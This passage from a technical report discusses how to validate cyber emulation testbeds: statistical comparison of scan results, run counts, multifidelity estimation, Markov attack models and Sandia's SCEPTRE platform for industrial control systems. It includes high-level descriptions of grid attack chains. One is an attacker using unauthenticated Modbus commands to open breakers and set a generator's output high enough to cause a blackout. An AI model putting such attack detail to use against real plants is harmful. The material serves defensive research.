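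The two groups had to agree on how to compare the results. At any given second, each testbed has 100 counts of, for example, the closed devices found so far. Let $F_1(x)$ be the share of runs on one testbed that have found at most $x$ devices, and $F_2(x)$ the share on the other. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, or KS test, uses the largest gap between the two, while the area metric adds up all the gaps:

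$$D = \max_x \left|F_1(x) - F_2(x)\right|, \qquad A = \sum_x \left|F_1(x) - F_2(x)\right| \Delta x$$

Suppose that after 20 seconds, 60 of the 100 runs on one testbed have found three closed devices and 40 have found four, while the 100 runs on the other testbed are split evenly. The gap at three devices is 0.1, so $D = 0.1$, and $A$ is 0.1 devices. With 100 runs on each side, the KS test treats two distributions as different, at the usual 95% level, only if $D$ exceeds about 0.19, so these two would pass. With 1,000 runs on each side, the limit drops to about 0.06, and the same gap would fail. A pass can therefore mean either that there is no difference or that there were too few runs to detect one.

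The groups also tried the t-test, which compares averages, and the relative Hausdorff distance, a measure from the study of large graphs, but found both unsuitable for this data. Nmap finds whole devices, so a few runs that are one device ahead can change the average a lot, which made the t-test fluctuate more than the KS test. The Hausdorff distance tended to jump as soon as the two step-shaped curves were slightly out of line. Tarman and colleagues recommend using the KS test together with the area metric, which shows small differences but has no accepted threshold for when two results count as the same.

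With a fixed order and no packet loss, the two testbeds found devices at identical rates. They recorded the counts once a second, so smaller timing differences would not have appeared. With random order and packet loss, the results were similar but not identical, and they agreed more closely for the fast scan than for the slow one. Neither emulator lets the experimenter control the random numbers its guests use, so the groups could not have reproduced each other's random runs exactly.

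The alarm times show how a statistical test can mislead. For the fast scan with a fixed order, they differed by only milliseconds, but the KS test gave a p-value of 0, which means a clear difference. For the slow scan with random order and packet loss, they differed by tens of seconds, but the p-value was 0.155, which means no significant difference. If every alarm sounds at 12.001 seconds on one testbed and at 12.004 on the other, the two sets of results don't overlap, so $D$ has its maximum value of 1 even though $A$ is only 0.003 seconds. A defender would care more about the slow scan's difference, because tens of seconds might matter in practice and three milliseconds don't.

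### What the written description left out

The groups had expected to reproduce the experiment from the paper and the shared files, but they also needed to talk to each other. The original paper did not cover scans in a fixed order, so they had to agree on which devices were open, closed or filtered, and on the order in which Nmap should scan them. The paper mentioned the Linux firewall tool that dropped packets but did not give the exact commands.

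The most serious problem was that one group restarted Snort between scans and the other left it running. Snort counts refusals over 60 seconds, so refusals from one scan could still be in the count when the next began, which changed the time of the alarm. The results differed considerably. The groups found the cause by exchanging their alert files and packet recordings, and the results agreed much better once both restarted Snort between scans.

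Published descriptions of Snort's alarm rule disagree. Pinar and colleagues write that Snort raises an alert at five refusals, while Tarman and colleagues write that the count has to exceed five. This didn't affect the comparison, since both groups ran the real program, but anyone building a mathematical model from the text would have to choose between the two thresholds.

Tarman and colleagues do not claim strict validation, since neither testbed had physical field devices. Two emulations can contain the same mistake, such as modeling a small industrial controller as an ordinary Linux computer. The reproduction also wasn't fully independent, because Sandia researchers helped fix the discrepancies and co-wrote the paper. The paper's strongest finding is that virtual machines and containers produced similar results for this scan.

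### Physical computers and real field devices

Sandia next ran the scan on a physical cluster called Carnac, with the same operating systems and applications as in the emulation. Pinar and colleagues report that device discovery and detection times both matched the emulation very well, but they give no figures. They attribute the agreement partly to the identical operating systems. The comparison checked the virtual hardware but could not show whether a Linux computer is a good substitute for a field device.

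In the final comparison, at Texas A&M's Resilient Energy Systems Lab, Huang, Wlazlo and colleagues examined how well emulated devices reproduce the behaviour of real industrial ones (*Validating an emulation-based cybersecurity model with a physical testbed*, 2023). Industrial devices often have slow processors, which could delay their replies and change the timing of the whole scan.

The lab had only a few such devices, so part of the experiment was emulated. An automation controller and three protective relays, which disconnect equipment when they detect a fault, represented the four open devices. Pinar and colleagues call these four remote terminal units, but Huang and colleagues explain that each one represents such a unit "for simplification". CORE emulated the eight closed devices. The twelve filtered devices needed no hardware because a firewall rule in the network switch could discard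 the probes.

Pinar and colleagues considered the open devices the most important because the attacker is looking for them. That is true for discovery, but Snort's alarm counts refusals, all of which came from emulated devices. The real hardware could affect the alarm only by changing how quickly Nmap moved through the list. The experiment was therefore a better test of what the attacker finds than of when Snort raises its alarm.

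Each side carried out 1,000 runs under a variety of conditions. In 2021, Pinar and colleagues reported preliminary results that supported the emulation, but they compared only device discovery because they ran out of time to compare detection times. Huang and colleagues later set out to cover detection as well. They applied the KS test and the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the recorded runs to estimate how much a result would vary by chance. They concluded that the emulation was "close enough" to the physical testbed.

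The strength of this conclusion depends partly on how the teams reached it. The Texas testbed needed its own scripts to run the experiment and collect the data, and the teams went back and forth debugging them until they were satisfied that the physical experiment was producing correct data. This is normal in experimental work, but it can favour agreement, because people are more likely to look for mistakes when the testbeds' results differ. A fairer test would finalise the scripts and set the acceptable error first, then compare the testbeds on a scenario that neither team had seen.

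The result also covers a narrow range of behaviour. In the hardware experiment, Nmap probed one port on each device, port 20000, which the industrial protocol DNP3 uses. A real relay and a Linux guest can accept a connection there in almost the same way, but an attacker who then sends commands to the relay uses much more of its software, which the scan doesn't test. Huang and colleagues suggest that others could use the same method for different attacks, such as traffic floods or message interception, but each would need its own comparison.

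### From single steps to a whole attack

A port scan is one step in a longer attack, and a whole attack is much harder to compare with a real system. Pinar and colleagues propose hierarchical validation. Researchers would first validate individual steps, such as the delivery of a malicious email or the control of a botnet. They would then validate several steps together, such as delivering malware, exploiting a weakness and taking control, and finally the whole attack. Pinar and colleagues describe this as current best practice and say that no standard exists.

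Checking each step of an attack first lets researchers locate a fault and fix it before it gets mixed up with others. They can also reuse a validated step in other attacks. If an emulation gets an essential step badly wrong, there is little reason to trust its results for the whole attack.

Agreement on the steps is much weaker evidence that the whole is right, because small errors accumulate. Suppose every step of a six-step attack succeeds 90% of the time in reality and 95% of the time in the emulation. Each step looks accurate, but the complete attack succeeds

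$$0.90^6 \approx 53\%$$

of the time in reality, compared with

$$0.95^6 \approx 74\%$$

in the emulation. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but the researchers can't count on that.

This calculation also assumes that each step's outcome doesn't depend on the earlier ones, but in a network it often does. If malware has already filled the sensor with traffic, Snort may miss refusals it would have counted on a quiet network. An administrator who has seen one alert may react faster to the next. Experiments that test each step separately, with a fresh sensor and no earlier alerts, wouldn't capture either effect.

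The disagreement over restarting Snort is a small example of how making a single step easier to validate can remove one of the ways steps affect each other. Restarting Snort made the scans independent and the testbeds comparable, which was the right choice for reproducing the experiment. But on a real network, Snort runs continuously, and refusals from a few seconds earlier count towards the next alarm.

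The published SECURE work reached the lowest level of this hierarchy for one step, the scan, and even there the field devices were partly emulated. For the command-and-control step, Vugrin, Hanson and colleagues tested a mathematical model against an emulation in *Experimental Validation of a Command and Control Traffic Detection Model*, but they did not test the emulation itself. Pinar and colleagues combined all the steps of the attack only in a Markov model, using experiments to estimate the probabilities for two of them. They do not report comparing any group of steps, or the complete attack, with a physical system.

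The probability that Snort detects the scan is one of those experimental inputs. Carnac's physical computers supported the detection times it is based on, but the 2021 comparison with real field devices did not cover those times. The Markov model therefore used this probability before anyone had checked that part of the emulation against industrial hardware.

The middle level would have been easier to reach than the top. The command-and-control and scanning experiments both used Snort and minimega, but in separate networks. A team could run both in one network, send all the traffic past the same sensor, and compare the detection rate with the rate predicted from the separate experiments. This would show whether the steps can be treated as independent, as the Markov model assumes, although it would not validate the emulation against a real system.

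## How many runs a conclusion needs

Sandia and Texas A&M each ran the port scan 1,000 times before comparing their testbeds, because no two scans were exactly alike. The number of runs needed depends mostly on how much the results vary and how small a difference matters. Most of Sandia's work on this question came from the SECURE project, which ended in 2021.

### SECURE and its attack chain

SECURE had three research elements. The first built emulations and tried to establish how far to trust them. The second, uncertainty quantification, estimated how uncertainty about the inputs, such as the amount of network traffic, affects the results. The third, adversarial optimisation, searched for the worst attack on a system and the best defence against it. In one example, Pinar and colleagues used a program to place seven new sensors on a map of the routes into a small power network. With invented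 detection probabilities, the best available attack escaped detection 72% of the time without the new sensors and 24% with them.

All three elements used the same attack scenario, which combined the methods of APT-3, a hacking group, with CRASHOVERRIDE, the malware thought to be behind the 2016 attack on Ukraine's power grid. Malware on an infected office computer first opens a command-and-control (C2) channel to a server on the internet. The attacker then moves to an engineering workstation in the control centre, scans for vulnerable field devices and runs CRASHOVERRIDE on them to cut off the power. The team emulated the C2 traffic and the scan, and connected emulated field devices to a simulated power grid for the last step.

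Pinar and colleagues recommend a workflow of seven steps: state the question, choose an approach, build the model, validate it, run the experiment, analyse the results and document everything. They consider "Will our intrusion detection software work efficiently?" too vague a question, but an experiment can measure how many alerts the software raises in 60 seconds for a given Nmap configuration. They also advise deciding early which statistic to estimate, such as the average number of alerts or the probability of more than ten. This choice affects the number of runs, because estimating the probability of a rare result takes many more runs than estimating an average.

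### Why identical settings give different results

Pinar and colleagues found large variation between emulation runs with the same settings. Programs start in a slightly different order each time, and the host and its guests are never in quite the same state. The traffic may also be random, which would cause variation even on a perfect emulator.

Suppose infected office computers send 20 packets a second to the attacker's server. Snort has a rule that matches 2% of them, and it catches 95% of those that match. The office also produces 200 ordinary packets a second, and one in 10,000 of these happens to match the rule. In ten seconds, Snort raises on average

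$$10 \times 0.95 \times (20 \times 0.02 + 200 \times 0.0001) \approx 4$$

alerts. If the packets arrive independently of each other, the number of alerts follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The standard deviation is therefore 2. About four runs in five would produce between two and six alerts, and one in 55 would produce none at all.

Repeating a run with identical settings, called replication, gives a more reliable average. The standard error of the average of $n$ runs is $2/\sqrt{n}$, so ten runs give a 95% margin of about ±1.2 alerts. Halving the margin requires four times as many runs, so a margin of ±0.2 alerts takes about 384.

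Comparing two conditions takes more runs the closer together they are. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two probabilities at the usual 95% level, an experimenter needs roughly

$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs of each condition. In SECURE's results, the defender detected the C2 traffic with a probability of 0.565 when Snort kept up with the traffic and 0.372 when it dropped packets. About 100 runs of each condition are enough to establish a difference of that size. The probabilities of detecting the fast and slow scans were 0.69 and 0.70. Confirming that difference would take about 33,000 scans of each kind, or 35 days of scanning one after another. No defender is likely to care about a difference of one percentage point, so the experimenter should decide which difference matters before choosing the number of runs.

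### Choosing the settings

Most experiments also vary several inputs. Each combination of input values is a design point, and a full factorial design covers every combination. Swiler, Geraci and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Cyber Emulation*, give the example of an attacker who sends requests to a name server in a victim's name, so that the server floods the victim with replies. They varied the server's link speed, processor cores and memory, and whether it kept a log. With three, five, four and two values respectively, this makes

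$$3 \times 5 \times 4 \times 2 = 120$$

combinations. Logging had the largest effect on both the server's processor load and the number of packets that reached the victim, followed by the number of cores. An experimenter who had left logging at its default setting would have missed the most important input.

Full factorial designs quickly become too large as inputs are added. Twelve inputs with three values each have 531,441 combinations, which would take more than two and a half years at 162 seconds a run. Pinar and colleagues therefore suggest full factorial designs only for up to five inputs with two or three values each. For inputs that vary continuously, they recommend sampling, for example with a Latin hypercube, which divides the range of each input into as many equally likely slices as there are design points and uses each slice once.

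One rule of thumb is to use at least ten design points per input, so twelve inputs need 120. If results vary between runs, each design point also needs replicates, and running ten replicates of all 120 points would take 54 hours. The rule works better when the output changes gradually. If an alarm sounds at the fifth refusal and never at the fourth, ten points may show that a threshold exists but not where it is.

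### The malware traffic study

SECURE's C2 study applied these ideas to Emotet, malware that first appeared in 2014 as a tool for stealing banking details and later infected more than a million computers. One program imitated the format and timing of Emotet's messages without infecting any guest in the emulation, another produced ordinary traffic, and Snort checked all of it against rules written for Emotet. A single generator simulated the traffic of several workstations. This setup was enough for counting alerts, but it could not show how malware spreads through an office.

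The team wanted to know how many alerts Snort would raise over time. They assumed that administrators would recognise an attack after enough alerts, but did not try to establish how many were enough.

The team also wrote a mathematical model in which packets arrive at random at given average rates. They compare Snort to a water filter of limited capacity, with excess water flowing around it. When too many packets arrive in the model, Snort no longer inspects all of them, so the number of alerts levels off. The team calibrated the model with some emulation runs and checked it against others. The model's average number of alerts generally stayed within the emulation's 95% confidence interval.

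The model had twelve uncertain inputs, and the team first wanted to know which of them mattered. They used a polynomial chaos expansion, which approximates the output $Q$ by a sum of polynomials in the inputs $x$:

$$Q(x) \approx \sum_k c_k \Psi_k(x)$$

The polynomials $\Psi_k$ are chosen so that any two are uncorrelated over the range of the inputs. With suitable scaling, each term except the constant contributes $c_k^2$ to the variance of the output. Adding the contributions of the terms that involve only one input gives the share of the variance caused by that input alone.

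The team used polynomials up to the third degree. With twelve inputs, this requires 455 coefficients, and an ordinary fit needs at least one design point per coefficient. Running 455 points with ten replicates each on the emulator would have taken over eight days, so the team fitted the polynomials to the mathematical model instead. The table shows the results for the first five seconds.

| Input | Range | Share of variance, all alerts | Share of variance, false alarms |
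|---|---|---|---|
| Infected workstations | 0–10 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Malware packets per second from each | 4–10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Share of malware packets that match a rule | 0.1–0.2 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary packets per second from each workstation | 5–100 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Share of ordinary packets that match a rule | 0.00001–0.001 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Snort's capacity (bytes per second) | 100,000–1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
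| Chance that Snort catches a matching malware packet | 0.90–0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For false alarms, the shares add up to only 0.72. The rest comes from interactions between inputs, mainly because the number of false alarms depends on the amount of ordinary traffic multiplied by the fraction that matches a rule.

These shares depend on the chosen ranges. Snort's chance of catching a matching packet has a share of zero because the team varied it only between 0.90 and 0.99, though a version of Snort that caught half the packets would raise about half as many alerts. The number of infected workstations has a large share partly because its range includes zero. Since the team used the mathematical model for this screening, they could have missed any influence that exists only in the emulation.

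For the emulation, they kept five inputs: the amounts of malicious and ordinary traffic, the share of each that matches a rule, and Snort's memory. They ran 40 settings with ten replicates each, although their own rule was to use at least 50 settings. Each replicate took 162 seconds, for a total of 18 hours. They analysed only the first ten seconds of traffic, so starting the guests and collecting the data probably took up most of each run.

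Ten replicates per setting is a reasonable choice for comparing settings, but an inefficient one for estimating the average over all of them. Let $\sigma_s^2$ be the variance between settings and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance between replicates. With $N$ settings and $R$ replicates each, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{NR}$$

Suppose the average is four alerts, the variance between replicates is 4, and the standard deviation between settings is 92% of the average, a figure the team reports for the later time steps. With 400 runs, testing 40 settings ten times each gives a standard error of 0.59 alerts, while testing 400 different settings once each gives 0.21 because it covers ten times as many settings.

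### Combining the emulation with a cheap model

The team instead improved the estimate with the mathematical model, which took only 0.01 seconds per setting. This method, multifidelity estimation, combines a few runs of a slow, accurate model with many runs of a faster, less accurate one. In the project's handbook, Pinar and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had applied it to cyber emulation before.

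Suppose the 40 emulated settings produce an average of 5.2 alerts, and the mathematical model gives 5.0 for the same settings. The team then runs the model on tens of thousands of other settings and gets an average of 4.6. The 40 settings evidently produce about 0.4 more alerts than is typical. Subtracting this from the emulation's average gives an adjusted average of 4.8.

The general formula, with $H$ for the emulation's results and $L$ for the cheap model's, is

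$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i + \alpha\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i - \frac{1}{rN}\sum_{j=1}^{rN} L_j\right)$$

The first term is the emulation's ordinary average over $N$ settings. The bracket is the low-fidelity model's average over the same $N$ settings minus its average over $r$ times as many settings, including the original ones. Both averages estimate the same quantity, so the bracket is zero on average, and the correction introduces no bias even if the low-fidelity model's results are always too high or too low.

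The weight $\alpha$ determines how much of the correction to apply. The best value is

$$\alpha = -\rho\,\frac{\sigma_H}{\sigma_L}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results and $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_L$ are their standard deviations. It is negative when the models rise and fall together, and in the example above it was $-1$. With this weight, the variance of the estimate is

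$$\frac{\sigma_H^2}{N}\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)\rho^2\right]$$

Without the low-fidelity model, the variance of the estimate would be $\sigma_H^2/N$. If the correlation between the two models' outputs is 0.5, even an unlimited number of low-fidelity runs removes only a quarter of that variance. If it is 0.98, they can remove 96%. The low-fidelity model therefore has to show which settings produce more alerts, even if it gets the number of alerts wrong.

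The cost of the models determines how many cheap runs are worthwhile. If one emulated setting costs $C_H$ and one cheap setting $C_L$, the most efficient ratio is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{C_H}{C_L} \times \frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

Emulating one setting with ten replicates took 1,620 seconds, 162,000 times as long as one run of the mathematical model. With a squared correlation just under 0.97, the formula gives about 2,171 mathematical-model runs per emulated setting, and the team used that ratio. They ran the mathematical model on 86,840 settings, which added less than 15 minutes to the 18 hours of emulation. Pinar and colleagues give the added time as 0.53 of an emulation run, where "run" means all ten replicates of a setting.

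In a second version, the team treated the mathematical model as random too. Each calculation then took a thousandth of a second and gave one possible number of alerts instead of the exact average. Averaging only a few of these numbers leaves noise that lowers the correlation with the emulation, while averaging many takes longer. The best compromise was between 100 and 300 replicates of the mathematical model, and the team chose 274. These calculations took about 77 minutes.

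Combining the emulation with the mathematical model reduced the variance by about 70% to 97%, depending on the time step, compared with using the emulation alone. With ten replicates of the mathematical model per setting and the same total computing time, the reduction was about 60% to 95%. To get the same precision from the emulation alone, the team would have needed about 130 settings in the worst case and more than 1,300, or 25 days of emulation, in the best case.

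The method helped most at later time steps, when the two models were more closely correlated. In the first second, Snort raises few alerts, so chance accounts for much more of the difference between settings.

A simulation that needs less computation can sometimes match an emulation more closely. In an earlier test, Swiler and colleagues estimated how many requests a web server could complete in a second, using a minimega emulation and two versions of an ns-3 simulation. The version that simulated ten requests took 1.6% as much computation as the emulation, and its results had a correlation of 0.86 with the emulation's. The version that simulated a single request took 0.2% as much and had a correlation of 0.90. For the same total computation, the combined estimates had about a quarter of the variance of the emulation alone.

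The narrower intervals apply only to the emulation's own average. Swiler and colleagues explicitly assume that the emulation has no bias. If a faulty virtual network card makes the emulated server too slow, combining the two models gives a more precise estimate of the wrong speed. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to write and check the faster model, which may exceed the time saved on emulation runs.

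### A chain of probabilities

SECURE's Markov model of the attack has nine states, from the start to "ready to attack", when the attacker can start damaging the grid. The probability of moving to the next state depends only on the current state. The table gives these probabilities for the two steps that the team measured.

| Step | Condition | Duration | Detected | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
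| Command and control | Snort inspects every packet | 16 s | 0.565 | 0.435 |
| Command and control | Snort drops packets | 16 s | 0.372 | 0.628 |
| Scan | Fast | 30 s | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Scan | Slow | 61 s | 0.70 | 0.30 |

If the two steps are independent, an attacker who scans fast gets through both without detection with a probability of

$$0.435 \times 0.31 \approx 0.13$$

When Snort drops packets during the C2 step, the probability rises to $0.628 \times 0.31 \approx 0.19$.

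The measurements alone allow a much wider range for the probability of passing both steps, from zero if no attacker escapes detection both times to 0.31 if every attacker who escapes it in the scan also escaped it earlier. Assuming independence gives a value between the two, which probably underestimates the attacker's chances. An attacker who gets past the first step is more likely to be facing a badly configured sensor or an understaffed security team, which would also make the second step easier.

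The Markov model also has no memory. Suppose a detected attacker simply returns to the C2 step and tries again. The average time to get through both steps is then

$$\frac{16 + 0.435 \times 30}{0.435 \times 0.31} \approx 215\ \text{seconds}$$

A persistent attacker would succeed in under four minutes, because the defender learns nothing from each detection and the attacker's chances stay the same. In practice, the defender would probably disconnect the infected computer after the first detection.

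For the other steps, Pinar and colleagues used expert judgement, published figures and evaluations by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that catalogues attackers' methods and tests how well security products detect them. The combined model gave plausible rankings. Better defenders delayed the attacker for longer, and an attacker who needed several field devices took longer than one who needed only one. The attacker was certain to succeed against a defender who could recognise only known traces of malware.

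The probability that the whole attack succeeds is much less certain than the probabilities of the measured steps. With 1,000 runs, the margin of error on a probability of 0.31 is about three percentage points. But if the experts can say only that the attacker passes another step with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, the combined probability for the three steps could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.11, and running the scan another 10,000 times would hardly narrow that range.

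Guesses also shaped one of the project's recommendations. Midway through SECURE, the team had few measurements, so they filled the model with estimates from experts and the literature. They found that improving detection in the "ready" state reduced the attacker's time there much more than improving it at any other step, and concluded that defenders should concentrate on finding malware in the control network. The defender detected a ready attacker with a probability of 0.005 per time step, so the attacker stayed in that state for 200 steps on average, and doubling the probability would cut this to 100.

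This result depends on the choice of measure. Better detection in the ready state shortens the attacker's stay but doesn't delay their arrival. An attacker who needs only a few steps to shut down a substation could do so almost as easily in 100 steps as in 200. Against such an attacker, the probability of reaching the ready state matters more, which favours detection at the earlier steps.

### Later experiments: noise and cliffs

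After SECURE, Sandia still had no general tool for this kind of study. *Designing for Resilience through Emulation* (DRE), a three-year project that ended in 2025, tried to provide one. It connected Dakota, Sandia's software for choosing design points and analysing results, to the tools that run the lab's industrial emulations and measure how well the emulated system withstands an attack.

In the project's first experiment, the worm in the port refuelling station, noise hid any effect of how often infected machines contacted the attacker. Thorpe and colleagues admit that they had wrongly assumed the model would behave the same way every time. Each experiment ran for an hour and the software could run only one at a time, so discovering the mistake late wasted a lot of time.

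Thorpe and colleagues now recommend starting with a noise study, which repeats the same settings to see how much the results vary. To find the source of the variation, the experimenter can test the simplest version of the system and add one layer at a time, such as the physical process and then the attack. The experimenter should fix any bugs and can remove artefacts of the emulator. But if real attacks would vary in the same way, removing the variation would make the model less realistic, so the experimenter should measure it instead. Thorpe and colleagues also suggest spot checks of five to ten runs at a few selected settings before a large experiment.

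They followed this advice in their second case, an attack that floods a power company's network to block an emergency command. They ran ten conditions 16 times each. With identical settings, the flood blocked the command in some runs but not in others, and the team decided this variation was worth keeping. They also learned from the runs that the attack program broke down when they changed its settings.

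For the main experiment, the team varied when the flood started and how long it lasted. They ran 36 settings with 40 replicates each, or 1,440 runs in all. Even at ten minutes a run, this would take ten days on one machine. By then they had modified the software to spread experiments over several machines, but each machine could still run only one at a time. They had so much trouble processing the data that their first results used only three replicates per setting, or 108 runs.

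Three replicates are too few for an outcome that varies this much. If the flood succeeds half the time, three runs will all have the same outcome a quarter of the time, so some settings would look completely safe or hopeless by chance. With 40 replicates, the 95% margin of error on that probability is about 15 percentage points.

Thorpe and colleagues used these results to train surrogate models, fast approximations that predict the emulation's results from its settings, but all of them performed poorly. The score for how well the system withstood the attack took only four values, and it changed abruptly between settings where the emergency command arrived in time and settings where it didn't. The team suggests that such abrupt changes may be inherent to cyber systems. In a later data set with more settings but fewer replicates, one surrogate appeared to fit reasonably well, but its confidence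 intervals were very wide.

The C2 study avoided this difficulty because its output was a count. Each additional malicious packet slightly raises the expected number of alerts, so a simple formula can predict the effect of a new setting. The result of the flooding attack, however, depended on whether a single command got through.

### How far the stockpile analogy goes

In their final report, Pinar and colleagues claim to have shown that experiments can support a science of cybersecurity, just as computer models support the assessment of the nuclear stockpile. They also acknowledge that no closed-form equations describe cyber systems. In slides from 2019, Pinar said that some uncertainty, such as uncertainty about the adversary's behaviour, is irreducible.

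The missing equations are a bigger problem for generalising from an experiment than for running it. The laws of physics still hold in untested conditions, and weapons scientists can also check their codes against records of past nuclear explosions. An emulation gives results for the settings the experimenters ran, and they can predict results for other settings only if they have a reason to expect similar behaviour, as they did for Snort's alerts but not for the flooding attack.

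The methods for measuring variation are easier to apply to emulation. Replicates, noise studies and confidence intervals require no governing equations, and the worm experiment shows what can happen when researchers don't use these methods. Multifidelity estimation is applicable when a fast model correlates highly with the emulation, which experimenters can check by emulating a few dozen settings.

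Unlike weapons scientists, security researchers also have to account for an opponent who chooses the conditions. SECURE's estimates of the average number of alerts assume that the amount of malicious traffic falls at random within a given range. A real attacker can look for the traffic level that Snort handles worst, and the average over the range then has little to do with the attacker's success. SECURE addressed this problem with adversarial optimisation, which searches for the most damaging attacks. In one of its power-grid calculations, the attacks found this way did much more damage than the worst of 1,000 random ones. The search uses a simplified mathematical model of the grid, so a team still has to emulate the attacks it finds to see whether they would work against real software.

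## Emulating power grids and industrial control systems

An emulated network can show that an attacker sent a command to a field device, but not what the command did to the plant. *SCEPTRE* (Sahakian, Abate and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a fictional power company. An attacker on the company's control network opens a circuit breaker, a switch that disconnects a power line, then sets the output of a nearby generator and closes the breaker again. The grid keeps running if the generator is set to 50 MW but blacks out at 100 MW. The two attacks differ by one number in one command, so recordings of the network traffic would look almost the same. A simulation of the grid alone could predict the blackout, but not whether an attacker could get the command to the generator's controller.

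SCEPTRE, Sandia's platform for industrial control systems, uses minimega to run the control network in virtual machines and a simulator to compute the state of the physical process. The emulated field devices read values from the simulator and write to it, as real ones would read sensors and operate switches. One reason for building SCEPTRE is the danger of testing on a live plant. Another, given in *SCEPTRE Overview for Workshop 2016* (Hart, Glatter and Henry, 2016), is that bench tests of a single device can miss effects that appear only in a larger network.

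According to Sahakian and colleagues, most testbeds for such systems specialise in either the control devices or the physical process. They name a few with aims similar to SCEPTRE's, including Argonne National Laboratory's Secure Cyber Testbed and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's powerNET, but add that government-only or commercial licences limit access to them. SCEPTRE is open source.

### From the operator's screen to the grid and back

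Operators control a plant through a screen called a human-machine interface (HMI). A SCADA server supplies the screen with data and passes on the operator's commands. An OPC server translates between the SCADA server and the field devices, which may use several protocols. The field devices, such as remote terminal units (RTUs) and programmable logic controllers (PLCs), connect directly to the equipment. SCEPTRE gives each of these machines its own guest, and the servers and screens can run the same commercial software as a real control room.

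Suppose an operator opens a breaker called G1CB1, a name from Sandia National Laboratories' *End-Process Simulations*. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *The SCEPTRE User App*, the parts of the system exchange data in roughly this order:

1. The HMI sends the operator's click to the SCADA server, which passes it to the OPC server.
2. The OPC server has a named entry, or tag, for every point on every field device. It finds the tag for the breaker and sends the right RTU a message in the industrial protocol DNP3.
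3. The message crosses the emulated control network, including any routers and firewalls, where a sensor such as Snort can inspect it.
4. The RTU decodes the message and matches the point to a variable in the simulation, `G1CB1.closed`. It sends the new value, 0, over a separate management network to a program called the provider.
5. The provider writes the value into the simulator, or solver, which recalculates the voltages and power flows with the breaker open.
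6. The provider sends the new state to all the field devices at once, and the RTU picks out the values for its own equipment.
7. The RTU reports the change to the OPC server in DNP3, and it travels back up to the operator's screen.

The breaker has one tag for commands and another for readings, which Sandia attributes to a restriction in DNP3. The screen can therefore show the state of the simulated breaker instead of repeating the command. If the simulator fails to open the breaker, a correctly configured screen still shows it as closed.

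The same path works with Modbus, an older and simpler protocol that uses port 502. A Modbus message contains little more than an operation number, the address of the value to change and the new value. It has no proof of who sent it, so an attacker who can reach the RTU can send one from another machine, and the RTU passes the command to the simulator as it would a genuine one.

The management network takes the place of the wires between a field device and its sensors and switches. Its traffic doesn't appear on the control network, so an attacker there can't see it. But every virtual field device needs a connection to the management network, so an attacker who took over an RTU's operating system would find a second network that no real RTU has, carrying readings from the whole plant. This problem doesn't arise when the attacker only sends commands to the RTUs.

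### Field devices and solvers

Sandia's bennu software supplies the protocol code for the virtual field devices, and its Python library, pybennu, supplies providers. The experimenter lists the points each device monitors and any rules it should apply, and a phenix app turns the list into settings files and start-up scripts. Sandia's documentation gives the example of a canal lock with two RTUs. Each RTU operates a gate according to boat sensors, but opens it only if the water level in the lock is within 0.1 of the level outside. The RTUs apply these rules themselves, so they could keep operating the gates if an attack cut them off from the control room.

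Solvers include PowerWorld, a commercial simulator for power grids, and Simulink, a general tool for modelling physical systems. Sandia has also modelled refineries, water treatment, pipelines and railways. Several of these models can run in one experiment, so a team can study how a failure in one system affects another.

A team can add its own solver in a few dozen lines of Python. In Sandia's heater example, the temperature moves one degree towards the chosen setting at each step. Field devices can change the setting and the on/off switch but can only read the temperature. An attacker who wants to overheat the room therefore has to raise the setting and wait, as in a real building.

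### Keeping the simulator in step

The guests run in real time, so the simulator must keep pace with them. A simulator that is faster than real time can wait at the end of each step. Sahakian and colleagues describe slower simulators as difficult to integrate because the delay grows with every step. If a simulator needs 60 milliseconds to compute 50 milliseconds of the process, it is 24 seconds late after two simulated minutes, and the field devices are reacting to a plant that no longer matches their clocks.

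For demanding power-grid models, SCEPTRE can use RTDS or OPAL-RT, special-purpose simulators that run in real time. The provider can store the simulator's time, its own time, and the difference in milliseconds with each measurement. The stored difference is always positive, so an experimenter has to compare the two times to see which clock was ahead.

Fasano, Lamb and colleagues (2020), in *Emulation Methodology of Programmable Logic Controllers for Cybersecurity Applications*, found that even small timing errors can distort results. They built a controller from a Raspberry Pi minicomputer and OpenPLC, an open-source control program, and compared it with a copy in a virtual machine. A simulation sent each controller a signal that jumped between 0 and 1, and the controller had to switch its output when the signal crossed 0.5. Both controllers ran their program every 250 milliseconds, and the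 team tested each in five 300-second runs.

The physical controller responded after 284 milliseconds on average and the virtual one after 281, a difference of about 1%. However, the simulation ran up to 50 milliseconds ahead of or behind real time, and some responses arrived after only 150 or 200 milliseconds. Fasano and colleagues considered responses this fast physically impossible for a controller with a 250-millisecond cycle and attributed them to the drift. Drift may not be the whole explanation, since a controller can respond in less than a full cycle if the signal changes just before it reads its inputs.

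They recommend keeping the accumulated error below one simulation step, which was 50 milliseconds in their tests. The simulator could also wait for the controller's response before each new step. This would remove the drift, but controllers whose calculations depend on elapsed time would need extra programming.

The network timing differed more. The virtual controller answered Modbus requests in 0.73 milliseconds on average, and the physical one took 1.78 milliseconds. The difference hardly affects a process simulated in 50-millisecond steps, but Fasano and colleagues conclude that someone monitoring the network could tell the two controllers apart.

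### Connecting real devices

Hardware-in-the-loop, the connection of real devices to an emulation, works at two levels in SCEPTRE. The first is a network connection, which is enough for a router. Sandia National Laboratories' *Hardware-in-the-Loop* explains that the experimenter plugs the device into a host and assigns that network port to the experiment's VLAN. The host's software switch removes the VLAN numbers from outgoing frames because most industrial devices can't interpret them.

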